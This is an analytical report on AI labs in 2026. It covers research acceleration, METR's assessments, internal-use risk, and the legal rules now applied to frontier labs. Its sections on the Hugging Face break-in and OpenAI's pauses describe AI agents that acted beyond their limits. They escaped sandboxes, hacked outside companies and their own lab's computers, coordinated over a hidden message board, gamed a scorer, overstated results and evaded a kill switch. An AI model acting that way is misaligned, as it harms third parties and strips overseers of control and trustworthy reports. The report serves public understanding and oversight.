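In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size and the questions' wording and lack of detail. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

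In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. METR had good reason to distrust such surveys. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge their effect.

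Code is also a poor measure. An October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, put the daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Research did not go anywhere near 45 times as fast. In an online discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR, readers worked through one reason. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, while the rest of the job takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

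$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

If *c* is one half and *k* is 45, the pace increases by a factor of 1.96. Even instant coding could only double the pace, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before.

In this simple model, the amount of code could also at most double. It has grown far more than that, so engineers must be writing code they would once have skipped. One participant in the discussion described testing many more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa's estimate depends on modeling assumptions that some colleagues at METR dispute.

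#### METR's estimate of a doubling

METR got a much closer look between August 12 and October 29, when it had a team inside Anthropic with the working hours of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

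They then compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained on a capabilities index before and after October 2025. The index is Anthropic's version of the one from Epoch AI. If scores rose by one point a month in the earlier period and by two points a month in the later one, progress was twice as fast. The result depends on which models METR includes and how it fits the trend:

| What METR compared | Speed-up |
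|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index had already begun rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the labs turned to reasoning models. If METR is right, the doubling came on top of that earlier acceleration.

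METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR's result covers only tasks that a program or a model can grade. METR cautions that there may be no such acceleration on messier work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

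METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it found no shortage of computing power or data that would soon slow Anthropic down. AI could not yet make very important contributions to training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

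Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, since a rival would want to copy a method that doubles the pace of research. But it means that competition limits what the public can learn about how fast the labs are moving. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the 6%.

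In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It was less certain in a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under two and called a speed-up of more than two "plausible". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

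The difference matters because Anthropic's AI research threshold depends on a doubling. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public wording was defensible. Chan and Huamani report that METR still thought the public version understated the acceleration.

#### Google and Epoch AI find less

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. Some of the evidence appears in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), which reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment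 in the project.

Both companies could be right, since Anthropic has relied more on coding agents and may have gained more from them. But on November 29, The News International reported an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the safety report from the month before. He may have been using the looser meaning of the term, or the situation may have changed within weeks. The two statements also had different purposes, since a significant speed-up is a warning sign in a safety report but good news in an interview about a company's progress.

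Epoch AI tested whether models can do the inventive part of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it gave two models a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments and asked them to invent a better way to train AI. It then compared their methods with a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

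This is more consistent with METR's findings than it first seems, because a model can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments, even if it rarely has an important new idea. It may also be good at smaller decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each proposed a next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude did at least as well 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Epoch AI's result is therefore evidence against full automation in October 2026, but not against a doubling of the pace.

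### Why the danger moves inside the lab

Testing before a release mainly protects against misuse by outsiders. Keeping a model inside the lab removes that risk, but a model that has hidden goals or takes reckless shortcuts can still do harm there, in places a customer's chatbot never reaches. Limiting a release to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, does not reduce this internal risk.

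Competition also affects internal use differently from release. A lab that delays a release loses sales, but delaying internal use slows its research, and how much depends on how far the new model improves on the one its staff already have. Suppose the current model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. If the lab tests the new model for 90 days before using it, it loses research that would take 18 days without AI, or about eight days with the new model. If the new model would make research four times as fast, the lab loses research that would take 180 days without AI, or 45 days with the new model. Waiting therefore sets research back most when the model is a big advance, which is also when testing matters most. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for such models.

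Some internal incidents have already become public. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall without being asked to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. It adds that the data were totals and that Claude did not access individual voters' records. The harm was small, but an agent working inside a lab had exceeded its instructions to finish a task. In September, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of misbehavior by their agents.

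#### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR made the first broad attempt to assess this danger at several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR added its own tests and the results of an exercise in which someone inside Anthropic had tried to find weaknesses in the company's defenses.

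The report asks whether AI agents could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into three parts, much as a detective would:

- Means: what harmful actions the agents could take.
- Motive: whether they might try.
- Opportunity: whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

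METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so the second finding may already be out of date. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The process improved on earlier outside tests because METR assessed companies rather than single models and didn't tie its schedule to a release. The companies had no right to approve the final report and received a draft only a week before publication.

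A company could withdraw from METR's report at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal was very relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more useful for judging the industry than for identifying careless labs. It does not cover xAI or the Chinese labs.

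METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

#### What outsiders tested on Gemini 4

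Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and harmful manipulation, all of which concern what a person could do with the model. The report's assessment of how far AI speeds up research has no such section, so that finding depends mainly on Google's own analysis. METR's work at Anthropic shows why a second opinion would help, since METR and Anthropic looked at much the same data and described the acceleration differently.

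Some models never get a public safety report. In September, OpenAI said it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems, and in November Axios reported that staff at AI companies feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Withholding such a model protects the public from misuse, but the danger inside the lab remains unless the lab's own staff and agents also stop using it.

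## The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses that followed, July to November 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had not told them to attack another company, and it did not realize what they had done until a week after the attack ended. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered the model.

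In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reported in August that there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

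### What the agents did

The agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent coordinated much of the work by giving others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

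Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected OpenAI's scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag and to reject it if they had not used the intended method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

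OpenAI's report describes the aim more simply than METR does, as a search for solutions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion. METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept going. In both accounts, the goal was a passing score. METR also found that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

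In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control of several parts. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and that it had found no effect on other models or data that customers use.

None of this led OpenAI to its agents at the time, but an attack on OpenAI itself eventually did. On July 19, agents in later test runs took control of some of OpenAI's research computers, which set off an alert. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among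 the agents' files and contacted the company.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events between July 7 and July 13. Their investigation did not cover July 19 or OpenAI's response. They had so many long transcripts that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgment calls, but it stood by its findings.

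Other labs have had similar trouble. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also said Claude had hacked three companies, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. The Hugging Face attack stands out for its scale. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack together.

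### How far haste was to blame

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Its report gives these dates:

- By May 26, agents in training had reached the internet, partly by sharing information on an earlier message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
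- On July 5, after heavy use by agents had knocked out the service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and spent that day and the next fixing weaknesses.
- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Some of their colleagues had seen the messages in May and June, which suggests poor communication as much as haste.

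Restarting the tests two days after finding such a serious compromise looks hasty. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, but the timing alone doesn't show that the launch affected the decision to restart. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistake if it believed it had fixed the problem.

The case that OpenAI had been hasty in training is stronger. OpenAI found afterwards that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems outside their task, and that both behaviors had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. Some training tasks were broken, and an agent could complete them only by going outside the limits set for it. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks but says that the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all. A lab could train on fewer tasks and check each one, but its models would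 probably improve more slowly.

OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent, because an agent that gives up easily can't finish long projects. Persistence is one of the main abilities the labs are competing on, and it made the cheating worse. The longer OpenAI let agents work on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. When it ran a monitoring system from one of its products on records of the attack, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions. The agents had written openly about their plans in their chains of thought, but OpenAI searched that text thoroughly only after the attack. The company had protected its customers better than its own research systems, even though its most capable models were in research.

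The break-in happened during a dangerous safety test, which OpenAI ran at great scale before it had a safe place to run it. It therefore doesn't fit the usual complaint that labs in a hurry skip safety tests.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

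OpenAI's own report supports part of this, because it shows that staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue or resume, but it doesn't establish why. To prove the claim about culture, California would need evidence such as internal messages or testimony about deadlines. According to the complaint, OpenAI has given investigators little beyond public information and heavily edited documents.

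The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The public has only the state's description of this admission, and the total could include anything from a brief sandbox breach to an attack on another company. If the figures are right, OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of the incidents.

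California and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert on July 19 led it to contact Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed an attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they aren't evidence against the charge that OpenAI handled its warnings badly.

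California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a $2,500 penalty for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably affect the race more than the penalties would.

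Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding more information. It describes the experimental model as released in July, but OpenAI had kept that model inside the company.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused one model before it learned of the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring and found that it kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up.

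In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the method on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own record attempts. OpenAI's poor containment had given a research result to its competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 built on the method when an outside company tested that model on the same problem.

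OpenAI stopped internal use of the model after incidents like this. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions minor and restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on July 20. It did not give the dates of the pause. The pause probably disrupted OpenAI's work little, since only some staff had been using the model and other research could continue.

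OpenAI responded to the break-in by stopping ExploitGym on July 20. By July 23, it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on July 29. On July 25, it stopped training and running the main model involved and any models derived from it. OpenAI lost the use of a model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, but one it had never planned to sell.

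On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its frontier models to bring its security, monitoring and alignment up to a new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of jobs remained paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the pause probably delayed capability research more than safety research.

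OpenAI also introduced a stricter rule for stopping runs. According to Fortune (2026), new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training or test. On June 27, staff had confirmed that the agents' activity was real but let the run continue, which the August rule would not have allowed.

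The rule did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports in its full title that the "kill switch failed", so staff could not rely on the mechanism for stopping a model. This time OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

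Before resuming, OpenAI built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened systems, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Outside testers with a few days and a limited budget could not have run such a search, but the search depends on the models reporting every weakness they find.

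### The November rules

OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier models no longer have live internet access during training, a change Campbell (2026) had reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

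The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If staff used all the time that the August rule allows, a model could keep working for about an hour after the monitors detected a problem. The agents in July took nearly 13 hours to gain broad control of Hugging Face's systems, so stopping them within an hour might have prevented the worst of it. Faster models would leave less time to respond, and the rule doesn't help if the monitors miss the problem.

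OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, as Google does, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. These reviews would catch some of the problems that led to the first pause, when staff were already using the long-running model. They would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were still in research, before either review. For models at that stage, the offline environment and the fast halt matter most.

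These rules make training more expensive even when nothing goes wrong. A model that trains offline can't practice on the live web, so OpenAI has to build copies of the websites and services the model needs. A rival that skips this work can train its agents more cheaply.

### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI's rivals kept developing their models while it paused training. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI's second pause ended, and launched it within two weeks. METR's investigation at Anthropic ran through both pauses and found that progress there was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic also held back in the second half of 2026, delaying training for six weeks, but no rival had promised to wait for OpenAI.

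Even so, OpenAI did not visibly fall behind, and in October it was still one of the labs close to the lead.

But a loss from pauses this short would be hard to see. Suppose OpenAI had made no progress at all during the two-week pause in August or the 11 days in September, 25 days altogether. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, its models would then have this fraction of the horizon they would otherwise have had:

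$$2^{-25/110} \approx 0.85$$

A 40-hour horizon would fall to 34 hours. METR's margins of error at such lengths are much wider than six hours, so outsiders could not reliably detect the difference. The real loss could be smaller, because some work continued during the pauses, or larger, because some jobs stayed on hold for more than two weeks.

OpenAI's decision in September to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems may have set it back more than either pause. Rebuilding a model can take much longer than 11 days, and the company loses the revenue the model would have earned. OpenAI had other models to sell, but a smaller lab might not.

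OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because its agents had attacked the company's own computers, given a research result to competitors and exposed it to lawsuits. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that a lab would stop over a danger that falls mostly on other people. They do suggest that a leading lab can stop some of its most important training for two weeks without dropping out of the race. Askell and colleagues thought the loss from being careful alone would discourage a company, but for a pause this short that loss seems to have been small. A 90-day pause would be a harder test, since by the same calculation it would cut the time horizon by about 43%.

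## What the law requires of labs in a hurry, 2025 to January 2027

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its training and when to start again. A law could take some of these decisions away from companies, or at least hold all companies to the same minimum standard. The European Union and California already have such laws, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the four laws limits how fast a lab may improve its models, and only the European rules mention how long a safety test should take.

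The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

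The state laws share most of their wording. New York amended its law to bring it closer to *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and Illinois modeled its own on both.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models presumed risky because training took over 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California, if the model is developed, deployed or operated in New York | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
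| Before release | Full risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators; report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Same as California | Publish a safety framework |
| Internal use | Only if the lab judges the risk acceptable | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same as California | Send the state regular summaries |
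| Length of testing | 20 business days, as an example | None | None | None |
| Who checks | AI Office | Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General | Attorney General; independent auditors from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

### What Europe asks for before a release

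A lab that signs the Code promises to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the model's "systemic" (large-scale) risks acceptable. The lab sets its own limits, but it has to justify them to the AI Office and leave a margin for error in case, for example, its tests missed an ability.

Every signatory to the Code has to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code came out in July 2025, so by signing it agreed to assess a risk it had decided not to track. Google added manipulation to its framework two months after the Code came out, perhaps partly because of it. A common minimum like this can work against a race, because a lab gains less by dropping a costly test if it and its rivals are still legally expected to run it.

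The Code also requires labs to give evaluators, both their own staff and outsiders, enough time to design, run and analyze their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The earlier record of testing times includes seven models released after the rules took effect in August 2025. Only GPT-5.6 had an outside test that clearly lasted at least 20 business days, and its testers would have had only about 17 without the staged release that the US government had requested.

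That doesn't prove any lab broke the rules. The 20 days are an example, not a minimum, and other testers may have had longer. The EU also had little power to act at first. The rules applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand information, inspect models or order recalls began only a year later.

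The Code is less precise about access. Evaluators should have "adequate access", which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activity, the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. But labs have to provide these only "as appropriate", so a lab could argue that letting evaluators send prompts and read the answers is enough for a particular test.

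The Code protects outside evaluators better once a model is on the market. Labs must give some evaluators free access, including to the chain of thought, and can't retaliate against those who follow the rules. Labs can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. Under OpenAI's contracts, by contrast, testers need written approval before they publish.

A lab can skip outside evaluators before release if it searched early, such as through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It can also skip them if the new model is no riskier than an earlier one that has passed a full assessment. This second exception requires detailed knowledge of the earlier model, so a lab can't use a rival's closed model for the comparison. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release.

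Competition still affects security under the Code, which doesn't require a lab to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so a lab may soon be free to stop guarding an aging model's weights.

The Code also lets a lab send its full report up to 15 business days after release, if the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith and the lab sends an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The full report has to cover changes that affect safety, such as a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. But the public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

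### What the states require

California is stricter about when reports appear. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer must publish its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside testing by the time it releases a new frontier model. Late reports like those on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would violate the law if the models were above its computing threshold. Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, but that would probably not have exempted it, since the law covers any model that a company makes available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

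SB 53 also makes a lab's own safety framework legally binding. Before the law, a lab that broke its safety promises mainly risked its reputation. Now a large developer that fails to follow its framework, or makes a misleading statement about following it, can be fined up to $1 million.

But the lab still writes the framework and can change it. After an important change, it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law didn't require it to keep the promise. A law that punishes broken promises but doesn't require strong ones also gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer wording.

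A dispute that same month showed how much the wording of a lab's framework matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment because OpenAI had treated the model as High in hacking capability. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

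SB 53 bars labs from punishing staff responsible for handling serious safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a violation of the law. This part of the law doesn't cover leaks to newspapers, but the testers who told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI was rushing its tests might have qualified if they had gone to the state instead.

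New York's law originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm alert, reports that the amended version cut both by 90%. The amended law has no whistleblower protections, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication rules without a new law. Large developers must register with this office every two years and help pay for it. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires labs to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

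Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a compliance audit, so the auditor mainly checks whether a lab has done what it was supposed to do, and a lab with a weak framework could pass. The audits are also infrequent for a field that moves this fast. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold between audits.

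### Whether the penalties are large enough

In Askell and colleagues' example of two companies, with the values used earlier, each company gained one point by being careless, whatever the other did. Suppose the state catches and fines a careless company with probability *q*, and the fine is *f*. Being careful is then the better choice if

$$qf > 1$$

A fine of 3 is enough if the state catches half of all violations. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be more than 10.

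The largest fines in California and the EU differ greatly. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue can release a model four weeks early by breaking a rule, and the new model raises its sales by 5%. The early release brings in about $77 million. California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, so breaking the rule pays even if the state always catches it. The EU's largest fine would be $600 million, so breaking the rule would pay only if the chance of that fine were below about 13%.

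The state fines could add up if a court found many violations, and a company may care more about bad publicity or losing customers than about $1 million. But the state laws probably affect the race mostly by making shortcuts visible. If a required report is missing on the day a model comes out, anyone can see that. An auditor can find problems inside the company that rivals and customers can't see, which raises *q*. Published reports also help labs judge how careful their competitors are, although a lab can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information if it describes the kind of information removed and why.

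Neither California nor the European Commission is publicly known to have fined a lab under these rules. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but it is seeking the much smaller penalties in the state's general consumer protection laws, not those in SB 53.

### What the laws can miss

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of the incident-reporting rules. California gives labs 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York will give them 72 hours. Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

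But the definition of such an incident is narrow. California and New York count four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights or tampers with them, which leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The risk has to be one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.
- A lab loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
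- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so the fourth kind is the most likely to apply. They got around OpenAI's controls and tried to fool its scoring program, in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But lawyers could argue over whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps the reports confidential and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymous summaries.

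The European deadline depends on the type of harm. Labs have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyberattack, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so under the five-day deadline its report would have been due by July 25. The Code may not cover a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, though it requires labs to report incidents throughout a model's life, including development.

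All of these reports come after something has gone wrong. The quarterly summaries on internal use could give a state earlier warning, but New York and California only receive them. Neither law requires a lab to get the state's approval, or to wait, before using a new model for its own research.

The computing thresholds leave other gaps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the model behind R1, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens:

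$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

R1's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, although METR found R1 only about four months behind the best models. Epoch AI's speculative estimates imply that training GPT-5 took around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it above the European threshold but below California's threshold for a frontier model.

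The Code's chairs also warned, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the European threshold might soon stop working as intended. They wrote that they had drafted the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

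### What Washington asks for

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order on advanced AI that called on agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector", as EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarizes it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

Under the order, the White House drew up a testing framework and reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that labs can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. In return, the government promises to keep their information confidential and protect their intellectual property. A full 30 days would be longer than most outside tests on record, but labs can submit a model later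 or choose not to submit it.

Even a voluntary request can slow a release, as the government's request about GPT-5.6 did. A lab has more reason to agree if it expects its rivals to get the same request.

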